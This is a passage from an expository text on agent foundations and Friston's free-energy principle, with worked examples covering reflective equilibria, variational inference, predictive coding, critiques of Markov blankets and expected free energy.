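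The agents need a predictor that can handle universes containing agents who use the same predictor to satisfy the condition. One option is to extend reflective oracles to universes. Meulemans and colleagues also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. Programs in its hypothesis class can consult it directly for predictions, whereas a reflective oracle answers queries about whether a probability exceeds some number. The inductor's predictions must therefore be consistent with the behaviour of programs that depend on them. The hypothesis class includes all computable universes and gives simpler ones more weight.

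The equilibrium is subjective because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can remain wrong. Suppose an agent has cooperated with another player for many rounds. It now gives 98.9% of its weight to universes in which both will cooperate next, 1% to universes in which both will defect, and 0.1% to universes in which only it will defect. To work out what would happen if it defected, the agent considers only the last two groups, whose weights are in the ratio 10 to 1. It expects the other player to cooperate with probability 1/11, so in that round defecting would be worth

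$$\tfrac{1}{11}\times 3+\tfrac{10}{11}\times 1\approx 1.18.$$

Cooperating would be worth 2. If the agent cares mainly about the current round, it keeps cooperating and never tests its belief about defecting. If the other player is actually a simple program that always cooperates, the agent could have earned 3 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, which requires policies to be optimal given the true similarities between agents, but they prove convergence to it only under additional conditions. Neither kind of equilibrium guarantees cooperation, because an agent that sees little connection between its choices and the other player's will still defect.

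### Can a maximiser believe that it is one?

An agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward may have trouble recognising that it does so. Joint AIXI can't recognise this exactly, because its hypotheses don't include its own policy. A reflective oracle or the reflective universal inductor avoids this problem by including the reward-maximising policy among the hypotheses.

Even then, the convergence theorem guarantees only that the agent will eventually predict its own actions correctly. Another hypothesis might predict the same actions without describing the agent as a maximiser, and observing those actions wouldn't distinguish the two. Early on, the agent may also expect itself to make mistakes that it won't make. These wrong predictions don't affect an embedded agent that searches its whole future, because it ignores its predictions about itself when planning. But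 they can mislead an agent that searches only one step ahead and relies on such predictions for the rest. The commuter would be misled in the same way if she wrongly doubted that she would use what she learned from her first ride.

A different problem would arise if the agent were sure that it would take the best action. Every worse action would then have probability zero, and the evidential rule would be undefined for those actions, because calculating what would follow from an action means dividing by its probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent's mixture must give every possible history a positive probability, including those in which the agent chooses a worse action. It is enough for the mixture to include a universe in which everything happens at random.

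## Variational free energy: perception as approximate inference

AIXI and related idealised agents apply Bayes' rule exactly to a vast class of hypotheses, which takes unlimited computing power or an oracle. A brain has neither, so Friston's theory relies on a method that statisticians use when applying Bayes' rule exactly would take too much computation. They start with a rough belief, score it using a quantity called variational free energy, and adjust the belief until the score stops improving.

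### Why exact inference is often out of reach

Suppose the commuter sees wet grass one morning and wonders whether it rained overnight. Rain is a hidden state, because she can't observe it directly, and the wet grass is her observation. Her generative model is a joint probability distribution over the two. It combines a prior, in which rain has probability 0.2, with a likelihood, in which wet grass has probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't.

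Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, giving 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for rain and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for no rain. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives the exact posterior, her updated belief, in which the probability of rain is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

The sum is easy here because it has only two terms. With 100 hidden causes that are each present or absent, it would have $2^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{30}$. If the hidden states vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, and *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) notes that this integral may have no exact solution. The posterior can also have an irregular shape that a short list of numbers can't describe.

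The variational method picks a manageable family of beliefs, such as all bell curves, and looks for the member $q$ with the smallest KL divergence from the exact posterior. Calculating this divergence requires the posterior, so the method minimizes free energy instead, which requires only $q$ and the generative model. Free energy differs from the divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on $q$, so the same $q$ minimizes both.

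### Free energy as a bound on surprisal

With $s$ for the hidden state and $o$ for the observation, the definition is

$$F=\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s,o)}.$$

Since $p(s,o)=p(s\mid o)\,p(o)$, where $p(s\mid o)$ is the exact posterior, this splits into two parts:

$$F=\underbrace{-\ln p(o)}_{\text{surprisal}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s\mid o)}}_{\text{divergence from the posterior}}.$$

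Surprisal measures how improbable the observation is under the model, not how surprised anyone feels. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Wet grass has a surprisal of $-\ln 0.26$, or about 1.35 nats. If the commuter thinks rain and no rain equally likely, her free energy is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.18}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.08}\approx 1.43.$$

The gap of 0.08 is the divergence of her belief from the posterior. Because a divergence is never negative, free energy is never below surprisal, and the two are equal only when her belief equals the posterior. Changing her belief can therefore lower her free energy by at most 0.08, and it does so when her belief in rain is 0.69.

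Splitting the joint probability the other way, as the likelihood $p(o\mid s)$ times the prior $p(s)$, gives

$$F=\underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}}_{\text{complexity}}-\underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\ln p(o\mid s)}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well it accounts for the observation. The table compares four beliefs (discrepancies of 0.01 are due to rounding).

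| Belief in rain | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the prior) | 0 | −1.86 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| 0.69 (the posterior) | 0.57 | −0.78 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.11 | 1.71 |

Certainty that it rained explains the wet grass best, but it departs too far from a prior that made rain unlikely.

With 100 hidden causes, free energy itself has $2^{100}$ terms unless the family of beliefs is simple. A common choice is to treat the causes as independent, so that a belief needs only 100 numbers. But minimising free energy finds a good belief only if the chosen family contains one, and this family may not. Suppose the commuter's model implies that either rain or a sprinkler wet the grass, with equal probability, but never both. A belief that treats rain and the sprinkler as independent can rule out the impossible combinations only by being certain of one explanation,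 so the best available belief is either "certainly rain" or "certainly the sprinkler". Its free energy is 0.69 nats above the surprisal.

The name comes from an analogy with physics. If $-\ln p(s,o)$ is called the energy of a state, $F$ equals the average energy minus the entropy of the belief, which resembles the formula for Helmholtz's thermodynamic free energy. For the undecided commuter, that is 2.12 − 0.69. But $F$ isn't a thermodynamic quantity, and a brain could lower it while using more metabolic energy. Buckley and colleagues point out that nobody can measure $F$ directly, because its value depends on which probabilities we take the brain's activity to represent. According to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Helmholtz never connected his free energy with his theory of perception. Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel first did so, in a neural network they named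 the Helmholtz machine.

### From free energy to prediction errors

A brain would also need a way to find the minimum. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) gives the example of a simple animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The animal expects sizes to average $v_p=3$, with a variance of $\Sigma_p=1$. Light intensity is on average the square of the size, and the animal's receptor adds noise with a variance of $\Sigma_u=1$. If the animal senses a light intensity of $u=2$, the light alone would suggest a size of about 1.4, which is smaller than the prior mean of 3.

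Suppose the animal's belief is concentrated around a single best guess, $\phi$. If the prior and the noise both follow bell curves, free energy becomes, apart from a constant,

$$F(\phi)=\frac{(\phi-v_p)^2}{2\Sigma_p}+\frac{(u-\phi^2)^2}{2\Sigma_u}.$$

Gradient descent means repeatedly moving the guess a little in the direction that lowers $F$ fastest:

$$\text{change in }\phi\;\propto\;-\frac{\phi-v_p}{\Sigma_p}+2\phi\,\frac{u-\phi^2}{\Sigma_u}.$$

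Both terms contain a prediction error. The difference $\phi-v_p$ is how far the guess is from the expected size, and $u-\phi^2$ is how far the light is from what the guess predicts. Dividing by a variance gives less weight to the less reliable source. Researchers call the reciprocal of the variance the precision.

The animal starts with a guess of 3, which predicts a light intensity of 9. The actual intensity is 2, so the error is −7, and multiplying by $2\phi=6$ gives −42. With a step size of 0.01, the guess falls to 2.58. The next step takes it to 2.34, and it eventually settles at about 1.57, where the two terms cancel. If the receptor's noise had a variance of 100 instead of 1, the guess would settle at 2.71, much closer to the prior.

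These updates don't require computing an integral. Bogacz shows that a small network can carry them out with one node for the guess and one for each error, while the connection strengths store the expected size and the variances. Gradient descent on the same quantity also adjusts these strengths, but in small steps over many pieces of food, so learning differs from perception mainly in speed. For example, the expected size moves towards the average of the animal's guesses.

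Predictive coding is a theory that the brain works this way, usually with many such networks stacked in layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the lower layer sends back only the error in that prediction. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed an influential model of this kind for the visual cortex in 1999, and Friston later connected it to free energy and extended it to learn variances.

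Simplifying to a single best guess leaves out how uncertain the animal should be. *Predictive Coding* (2021) shows that using a narrow bell curve instead gives the same expression, apart from a term the paper treats as constant. Without that term, the expression is no longer a bound on surprisal. With the other constants restored, its minimum in the food example is about 2.97, below the light's surprisal of about 3.24. The step from free energy to prediction errors also depends on the bell curves. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, say that prediction errors are the gradients of free energy only under this kind of assumption.

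### Changing what is sensed

Once the commuter observes wet grass, the surprisal of that observation is 1.35 nats, whatever she believes. She can lower surprisal only by changing what she observes. If she covers the lawn overnight and finds it dry, that observation has a probability of 0.74 under the original model and a surprisal of 0.30 nats.

Dry grass is more probable under her model, but nothing in this calculation makes it desirable. An agent that acts to lower surprisal will therefore behave sensibly only if its model assigns high probability to what is good for it. A fish, for instance, has to expect to be in water. Buckley and colleagues call this an implicit assumption of the theory and suggest that evolution may have supplied the right expectations.

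They demonstrate the idea with a simulated agent on a line near a heat source. The agent senses a temperature of 20, but its model predicts that its temperature will drift towards 4. At first it can't move. If it trusts its senses far more than its model, it estimates the temperature correctly. If it trusts both equally, its estimate settles between the sensed and the expected temperature, and no change of belief can remove the remaining conflict. When the agent is allowed to move, it goes away from the heat until it senses 4. The expectation was false while the agent stood still, but the agent made it true by moving, so the expectation works as a goal.

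To move in the right direction, the agent has to know how its movements change what it senses, and Buckley and colleagues build this knowledge into the agent. Friston and Parr suggest that animals can rely on reflexes. On their account, the brain predicts the signals that receptors in the muscles would send if the arm were already moving, and reflexes contract the muscles until the signals match.

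This kind of action responds to present errors. Choosing between plans requires scoring observations that haven't happened yet, which expected free energy is designed to do.

### The theorem and the hypotheses built on it

The inequality between free energy and surprisal is a theorem that holds for any belief and any generative model, whether a brain or a computer does the calculation. Machine-learning researchers train some neural networks by maximising the negative of free energy, which they call the evidence lower bound. The success of this method shows that it is useful, but it isn't evidence that brains use it.

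The idea that brains perceive by minimising free energy is a scientific hypothesis that could be false, and behaviour alone is weak evidence for it. Friston and Parr cite theorems widely interpreted as showing that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs, so a surprising action can always be explained by choosing different beliefs. Recordings of neural activity provide a better test, because predictive coding specifies which signals travel where in the brain.

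*Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* (Walsh, McGovern and colleagues, 2020) describes responses to missing stimuli as perhaps the most compelling example of a possible error signal. When an expected stimulus doesn't appear, the visual cortex can respond in a place and manner specific to that stimulus, which is hard to explain if neurons only pass on what the eye receives. But the response might come from neurons that carry the prediction rather than the error. Most of these experiments measured large populations of neurons, so they couldn't easily separate the two.

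The brain also responds less to repeated stimuli, which fits predictive coding if repetition makes a stimulus easier to predict. Fatigue-like adaptation in neurons explains this equally well. To separate these explanations, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared expected and unexpected repetitions of a stimulus. A face-selective area responded less when the repetition was expected, a difference that adaptation alone wouldn't produce.

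More detailed evidence comes from brain scans that distinguish the layers of the cortex. Predictive coding usually places predictions in the deep layers and errors in the superficial ones. Walsh and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw an illusory triangle showed corresponding activity in the deep layers of the primary visual cortex. *RDoC Framework Through the Lens of Predictive Processing* cites another in which unexpected events produced responses in the superficial layers. These results fit the theory, but they are better evidence that the brain uses predictions and errors than that it minimises free energy. Walsh and colleagues note that other biologically plausible accounts of prediction in the brain don't necessarily involve minimising prediction errors.

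Friston's broadest claim is that anything that persists by keeping to its characteristic states, not just a brain, can be described as if it were minimising free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) treats this principle as mathematics and only the specific generative models built with it as falsifiable. Ramstead takes the same view.

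## The free-energy principle as a claim about physical systems

In its broadest form, the free-energy principle starts from the physics of a system with a boundary and doesn't assume a brain. Here the generative model is the system's own long-run statistics.

### The premises

Friston and colleagues derive this in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. Their argument has four premises.

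The first concerns the whole system, meaning the thing together with its surroundings. Its state $z$ changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z) + \omega,$$

where $f$ is the flow (how the state would change without noise) and $\omega$ is random noise. The system also settles into a steady state, a probability distribution $p(z)$ that no longer changes even though the state itself keeps moving. With $\Im(z) = -\ln p(z)$ for surprisal, one can then rewrite the flow, in the simplest case, as

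$$f(z) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(z).$$

The term with $\Gamma$, the strength of the noise, moves the system towards more probable states. The term with $Q$ circulates it among equally probable ones, like stirred coffee in a cup. Physicists call this solenoidal flow. A system at thermodynamic equilibrium has none, but living things are never at equilibrium.

The second premise divides the state into external, sensory, active and internal parts. External states don't directly influence active or internal ones, and internal states don't directly influence external or sensory ones. In a cell, the sensory states might be those of the membrane's surface, and the active states those of the protein filaments underneath.

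According to the third premise, the sensory and active states form a Markov blanket. Once we know them, the internal states $\mu$ carry no further information about the external states $\eta$:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid s, a) = p(\eta \mid s, a)\,p(\mu \mid s, a).$$

The fourth is that each sensory state has a most likely internal state and an average external state, and that a smooth function maps that internal state to that external state.

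The conclusion is that we can read the most likely internal state as encoding a belief about external states, and that internal and active states tend to move as if they were reducing the free energy of that belief.

### A linear example

Consider an unheated hut with a thick wall. Let $y$ be the temperature of the air outside, $s$ that of the wall's outer face, $a$ that of its inner face and $x$ that of the room, all measured as differences from their long-run averages. Suppose they follow

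$$\begin{aligned}
\dot y &= -y + \tfrac12 s + \text{noise}, & \dot s &= -s + \tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 a + \text{noise},\\
\dot a &= -a + \tfrac12 s + \tfrac12 x + \text{noise}, & \dot x &= -x + \tfrac12 a + \text{noise},
\end{aligned}$$

where the dots mean rates of change and all the noise has strength $\Gamma = 1$. Each temperature drifts back towards its average and is pulled by its neighbours. Neighbours pull on each other equally, so there is no solenoidal flow, and the surprisal of a state is

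$$\tfrac12\,(y^2+s^2+a^2+x^2) - \tfrac12\,(ys+sa+ax) + \text{a constant}.$$

No term contains both $y$ and $x$, so the wall is an exact blanket. The correlation between outdoor and room temperature is 0.25 overall, but zero once we know the temperatures of both faces of the wall.

If the outer face is 3 degrees above its average, the most likely values are 1.5 for the outside air, 2 for the inner face and 1 for the room. The proportions are the same for every value of $s$, so the function in the fourth premise multiplies by 1.5.

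If the outer face is held at 3 and noise is ignored, the inner face and the room warm from 0 to 2 and 1, respectively. Friston and colleagues define the belief as the exact distribution of the outside given the sensory states, so its free energy equals the surprisal of the hut's states. This quantity falls by 1.5 nats as the hut warms, and the room's final temperature encodes the correct estimate of the weather.

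All four premises hold, and so does the conclusion. But the hut only conducts heat, so a system can satisfy the premises without doing anything we would ordinarily call inference.

### When a boundary isn't a blanket

The second and third premises sound alike, and papers on the principle have used both as the definition of a Markov blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables, like the hut, and no direct influence between inside and outside. The correlation between the internal and external variables is about 0.44, and fixing the supposed blanket only lowers it to about 0.15. This can happen because an outside influence may pass through the boundary and still affect the inside after the boundary has changed, so fixing the boundary's present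 state doesn't remove all of the correlation.

This problem doesn't arise for the hut because its couplings are symmetrical. The outer face of its wall warms the outside air as strongly as the air warms the face, whereas a real hut has almost no effect on the weather. If we remove that effect and leave the other three equations unchanged, the correlation between outdoor and room temperature is about 0.015, and fixing both faces of the wall changes it to about −0.016 instead of zero.

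*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how often linear systems meet the conditions. If the couplings are weak, the blanket is nearly exact. With couplings of 0.1, holding the blanket states fixed typically leaves a correlation of about 0.005 between internal and external states. But exact blankets occur only for special combinations of couplings.

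Solenoidal flow, or circulation, causes more trouble. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) ruled out circulation that links internal with external states, among other combinations. Aguilera and colleagues found that removing all circulation between the four blocks requires influences between them to be equally strong in both directions. Living things are unlikely to meet this condition because their exchanges of energy and matter with their surroundings tend to be asymmetric.

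Biehl and colleagues pointed out that under such restrictions, internal states can't directly influence sensory ones, so by symmetry sensory states can't directly influence internal ones. The four blocks form a chain, as in the hut, where the outer face affects the room only through the inner face. In an animal, the eyes could then influence the brain only through the muscles. The 2022 version of the principle permits circulation between active and internal states, and between external and sensory ones, so the blocks no longer have to form a chain.

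Nonlinear systems can also lack blankets. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two six-variable systems with no direct link between inside and outside. The first was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, a standard example of chaos. An earlier paper by Friston and others had found a blanket there after approximating the steady state with a bell curve. Aguilera and colleagues dropped that approximation, used ten million simulated trajectories instead, and found that the inside and outside remained dependent. The second system was a network of units that switch between two values. It had an exact blanket at equilibrium, but the remaining dependence between inside and outside tended to grow as the network moved further from equilibrium.

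### What carries the belief

A system with a perfect blanket still has to satisfy the conclusion. In 2013, Friston stated the conclusion as a lemma, which holds that for some belief that depends only on the internal states, internal and active states move down the slope of the free energy.

Biehl and colleagues found a gap in the proof. Under the lemma's assumptions, internal and active states already move down the slope of their own surprisal. Free energy is surprisal plus the divergence of the belief from the exact posterior. If noise affects every variable, the states can follow the slopes of both surprisal and free energy only if changing an internal or active state never alters the divergence. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems for which no belief of the required kind meets this condition. They also showed that a divergence that meets it can be arbitrarily large, so the motion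 could fit the lemma while the belief remained far from the exact posterior.

In newer versions, the belief depends on the *most likely* internal state given the boundary, instead of the actual one, so the divergence is zero by definition. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to this version, but they regard it as a different proposal, because the most likely internal state is a function of the boundary. In the hut, it is always a third of the outer face's temperature, so someone who knew that temperature would learn nothing more about the weather from the most likely internal state.

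The room's actual temperature is a poor guide to the outdoor temperature. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives an estimate with a typical error of 2 degrees, whereas always guessing the average outdoor temperature would give a typical error of about 1.3 degrees. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) confines the strongest form of the claim to things large enough for random fluctuations to average out, so that the internal states follow their most likely path. The hut is too small for that, because each part is described by a single noisy number.

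Aguilera and colleagues object to another step in the derivation, which treats the average rate of change as the rate of change of the average. When the outer face of the hut is at 3, the outside air averages 1.5, and its average rate of change is $-1.5 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 0$, which suggests that the most likely outdoor temperature is not changing. But the outer face is cooling by an average of 1.25 degrees per unit of time. The most likely outdoor temperature is always half the outer face's temperature, so it is falling by about 0.6 degrees per unit of time.

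Friston and his co-authors have since said that the inferential reading holds only on average, over many repetitions. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, from which we can learn little about what one organism will do next.

### Large systems, whole histories and moving boundaries

Defenders of the principle have several replies to the objection about missing blankets. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree that a missing coupling guarantees independence only in certain cases, but they expect blankets to become likely in systems with very many variables that each influence only a few others. In such systems, the terms that break a blanket are products of long lists of mostly zeros, so they tend to vanish.

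*One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) goes further, citing a proof by the mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel about "soft" blankets, which let some dependence through. The proof shows that a blanket index, which is zero when the blanket is perfect, tends to zero as a system grows. This is a serious answer to counterexamples with four or six variables, and the 2022 tests by Aguilera and his co-authors don't settle the question for large systems. But a result about the limit doesn't establish whether a particular cell is large enough. Some influences also bypass the boundary entirely. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the examples of X-rays and gravity, which act on neurons without passing through the senses.

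Another reply uses histories instead of states. Suppose we have complete temperature records for both faces of the hut's wall and know the starting temperatures of the room and the outside air. We can then learn nothing more about the room's record from the outdoor record. This is true even if the hut has no effect on the weather, because the noise in different places is independent and no part of the wall responds directly to both the room and the outside air. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of the principle based on such histories, or paths, that doesn't need a steady state.

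The path version avoids most of the counterexamples, but its condition is much easier to meet. A blanket now follows directly from the second premise, so almost anything that interacts with its surroundings through an interface has one.

A third problem is that many things don't keep the same boundary. A candle flame continually replaces its matter, so no fixed set of molecules can be its blanket. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) present an algorithm that lets the boundary move. It labels each of many small elements as part of an object's interior, its boundary or the environment. These labels can change over time, and the algorithm favours divisions that make the overall motion simple to describe. In small numerical experiments, it found sensible parts in a burning fuse, a simulated cell and Newton's cradle.

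This shows that a blanket can move with a flame, but not that the flame infers anything. Beck and Ramstead themselves write that a blanket indicates a possible division of a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else". They also acknowledge that systems with blankets over paths generally don't have blankets in their steady states, as the original critics had argued.

### Whose boundary is it?

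Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a different objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They argue that researchers find Markov blankets in statistical models and then draw conclusions about real boundaries in the world. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for statistical models. If a doctor's model links smoking, tar and cancer, she can use a blanket to work out which variables to ignore when predicting one of the others. The blanket is part of her model, and a different choice of variables would give a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "Pearl blanket". A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the edge of a cell.

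*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts the warning but places the two kinds on a continuum. A researcher can begin with a purely statistical boundary and add detail about the mechanism that maintains it, such as how a cell rebuilds its own membrane. Each addition makes the model's claims about the real boundary more specific. This seems right, but most of the evidence for a physical boundary would then come from the added detail.

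Vicente Raja and colleagues (2021) called the procedure a "Markov blanket trick", because a modeller can draw a boundary around almost any system after the fact and redescribe its behaviour as inference. It is therefore hard to see what could count against the principle. They also argued that some interesting systems, such as flames, have no blanket and so fall outside it. Ramstead replies that this second argument is valid but has a false premise, because large systems almost always have soft blankets. His reply answers the objection that the principle covers too little, but makes it harder to answer the objection that it covers too much, since nearly every large system would qualify.

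### A test on self-replicating spots

To answer the charge that this is a trick, one can choose the boundary first and then check whether it works as a blanket. Pearson (2026) did this with simulated chemistry in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* In the Gray–Scott model, one chemical feeds on another as both spread through a flat dish. Pearson had shown in 1993 that the model can produce spots that grow and divide. When crowded, the spots also compete for food and die.

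These spots are good candidates for blankets. They have clear edges, they last and reproduce, and their chemicals spread only locally. Friston had argued in 2013 that short-range forces should make distant parts of a system conditionally independent.

Pearson measured the average concentration of the feeding chemical in a spot's core (the interior) and in a ring just outside its edge (the exterior). He treated the net flow of both chemicals across the edge as the blanket. He estimated how much information the interior and exterior carry about each other from about 96,000 observations of spots in one long simulation.

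| What is held fixed | Remaining dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 |

A perfect blanket would bring the dependence to zero. Fixing the flow instead raised the dependence by about 73%, although by a cruder test that detects only linear relationships, doing so removed 38% of the shared variance. Three further sets of simulations, 2,500 in all, and a second way of outlining the spots gave broadly similar results.

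Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If we roll two dice, we can't learn anything about one by looking at the other. But once we know that the first shows two more than the second, we can work out either from the other. The difference is a common effect of the two dice, which statisticians call a collider. Fixing the concentration at the edge, which isn't a difference between the two sides, lowered the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

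When Pearson used a thicker boundary, fixing the flow and the average concentrations in a band about one spot radius wide around the spot, the interior and the region beyond the band became almost independent. He repeated the test on same-sized disks with no spot, and an even thinner band was enough. The screening therefore comes from chemicals spreading locally, and can't be used to tell a spot from an empty patch of the dish.

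He also computed a variational free energy for the spots. It rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, but a simple measure of how far the spot's shape was from the average followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. No part of the chemistry calculates either number. A free energy that rises and falls around important events in a system's life is therefore weak evidence that the system is performing inference.

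Pearson's test compared only averages of the interior and exterior, not every detail. Friston's derivation assumes some noise, but the simulated chemistry has none. The test also covers only single moments, so it doesn't address the path version. The evidence is one preprint about one setting of one model, and Pearson reports using an AI system extensively for the code, the analyses and the text. The result counts against the claim that a visible, lasting edge will automatically serve as a blanket at each moment, but it doesn't affect the mathematics.

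### Can the principle be wrong?

Friston and colleagues compare the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which predicts a ball's path once someone specifies the ball and the forces on it, but isn't a guide to throwing. On this view, only the particular generative models researchers build with the free-energy principle can fail a test.

The Gray–Scott test suggests that the principle can also fail in the choice of blanket. If a researcher names the blanket's variables in advance, an experiment can show that they don't separate inside from outside. A defender can always answer that the real blanket is thicker, or exists only over histories. Either answer may be correct, but if researchers may change the blanket after every failure, Raja and colleagues are right that no result could count against the principle. Pearson kept the flow as his main blanket for this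 reason, even after the concentrations had done better.

The principle is therefore best treated as a framework for building models. The theorems are true of systems that meet their conditions, but whether a cell or a brain meets them is an empirical question.

### Stones, thermostats and agents

The hut is hardly an agent, yet it satisfies all four premises. A stone lying in the sun is much the same, with its surface as the blanket and its interior in place of the room. Seth and colleagues discuss the Watt governor, a spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. They accept that an outside observer can describe it as performing inference, but say that it *is* a model of its surroundings rather than *having* one. A brain that predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors is a better candidate for having a model. On their view, we should accept that the brain has one if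 this leads to predictions we wouldn't otherwise have made.

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues try to draw the line within the mathematics. They call any bounded thing a particle and sort particles in three ways:

- An active particle has active states, and an inert one has none.
- Random fluctuations affect a dissipative particle but are negligible in a conservative one.
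- In an ordinary particle, active states directly influence internal states. A strange particle is a conservative one whose active states influence its internal states only through the senses.

A strange particle's actions, like the world outside it, are hidden from its internal states, which therefore behave as if they were inferring both. Similarly, we learn where our hand is by seeing and feeling it. Friston and colleagues say that this gives strange particles an *apparent* autonomy, and that such particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. They also derive from it a tendency to seek both information and preferred outcomes, which they express as minimising expected free energy.

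The hut is ordinary because the inner face of the wall warms the room directly, and a stone's surface warms its interior in the same way. The distinction therefore excludes both, but it may not exclude a thermostat. When a thermostat turns on the heating, the heater influences the switch only by warming the air around the sensor. If the noise is small enough to ignore, the thermostat appears to have the coupling of a strange particle.

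One could exclude the thermostat by requiring more internal structure. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* already limits the straightforward use of the principle to things that have more internal states than sensory ones and more active states than sensory ones. A thermostat with one of each would fail that test, as would the hut, but a thermostat with one sensor and several internal and active parts could pass. A stronger requirement might be that the internal states represent several possible actions and their later consequences. That would separate a planner from a thermostat, but it would be an additional assumption about the system's generative model. Neither having a Markov blanket nor being strange guarantees that a system represents actions and consequences in this way.

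## Expected free energy: how active-inference agents choose actions

To plan, an agent has to compare outcomes that haven't happened yet. An active-inference agent does this by calculating the expected free energy, written $G$, of each course of action it is considering. It favours the one with the lowest $G$.

### The definition and its two forms

Let $u$ be a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions. Papers on active inference often call this a policy, but unlike the policies in earlier sections, it doesn't respond to what the agent observes along the way. For each plan, the agent's generative model predicts how likely each hidden state is, $q(s\mid u)$. Together with the likelihood $p(o\mid s)$, this gives the probability of each outcome, $q(o\mid u)$. The agent's wants go into a preference prior, $\hat p(o)$, which gives high probability to the outcomes it prefers. Then

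$$G(u)=\sum_{s,o} q(s\mid u)\,p(o\mid s)\,\big[\ln q(s\mid u)-\ln q(s\mid o,u)-\ln\hat p(o)\big],$$

where $q(s\mid o,u)$ is the belief the agent would hold after observing $o$. Grouping the terms gives the first form:

$$G(u)=\underbrace{-\sum_o q(o\mid u)\ln\hat p(o)}_{\text{preference cost}}-\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid u)\sum_s q(s\mid o,u)\ln\frac{q(s\mid o,u)}{q(s\mid u)}}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

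Preference cost is high if the plan leads to unwanted outcomes. Information gain is how much the agent expects the outcome to change its belief about the hidden state.

By Bayes' rule, $q(s\mid o,u)/q(s\mid u)$ equals $p(o\mid s)/q(o\mid u)$. Substituting this into the definition gives the second form:

$$G(u)=\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid u)\ln\frac{q(o\mid u)}{\hat p(o)}}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s\mid u)\Big[-\sum_o p(o\mid s)\ln p(o\mid s)\Big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

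Risk is the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the outcome would be even if the agent knew the hidden state.

The two forms are equal if they use the same preferences over outcomes and the agent's future beliefs follow from its predictions by Bayes' rule. If the agent only approximates Bayes' rule, it will learn less from the outcome, and the first form will be larger than the second by the expected divergence of the approximate belief from the exact one.

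### Looking or waiting

Suppose there are two equally likely hidden states. Looking reveals the state through one of two outcomes, each with a preference of 0.3. Waiting always produces a third outcome, with a preference of 0.4. Watching a screen produces one of the first two outcomes at random, whatever the state. All values are in nats.

| Action | Preference cost | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | $G$ |
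|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Wait | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Watch the random screen | 1.20 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

The preference term for looking is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20. Looking also reveals which of two equally likely states is the true one, and subtracting this information gain of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, leaves an expected free energy of 0.51. The agent looks because 0.51 is less than the 0.92 for waiting. Without the information gain it would wait, because 0.92 is less than 1.20.

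The second form gives the same numbers but a different explanation. Looking and waiting both have zero ambiguity, so they differ only in risk. Looking has lower risk because its possible outcomes together make up 60% of the preferred distribution, while waiting always produces one outcome that makes up only 40%. The random screen has the same spread of outcomes as looking, but it also has ambiguity, so the agent isn't attracted to noise for its own sake.

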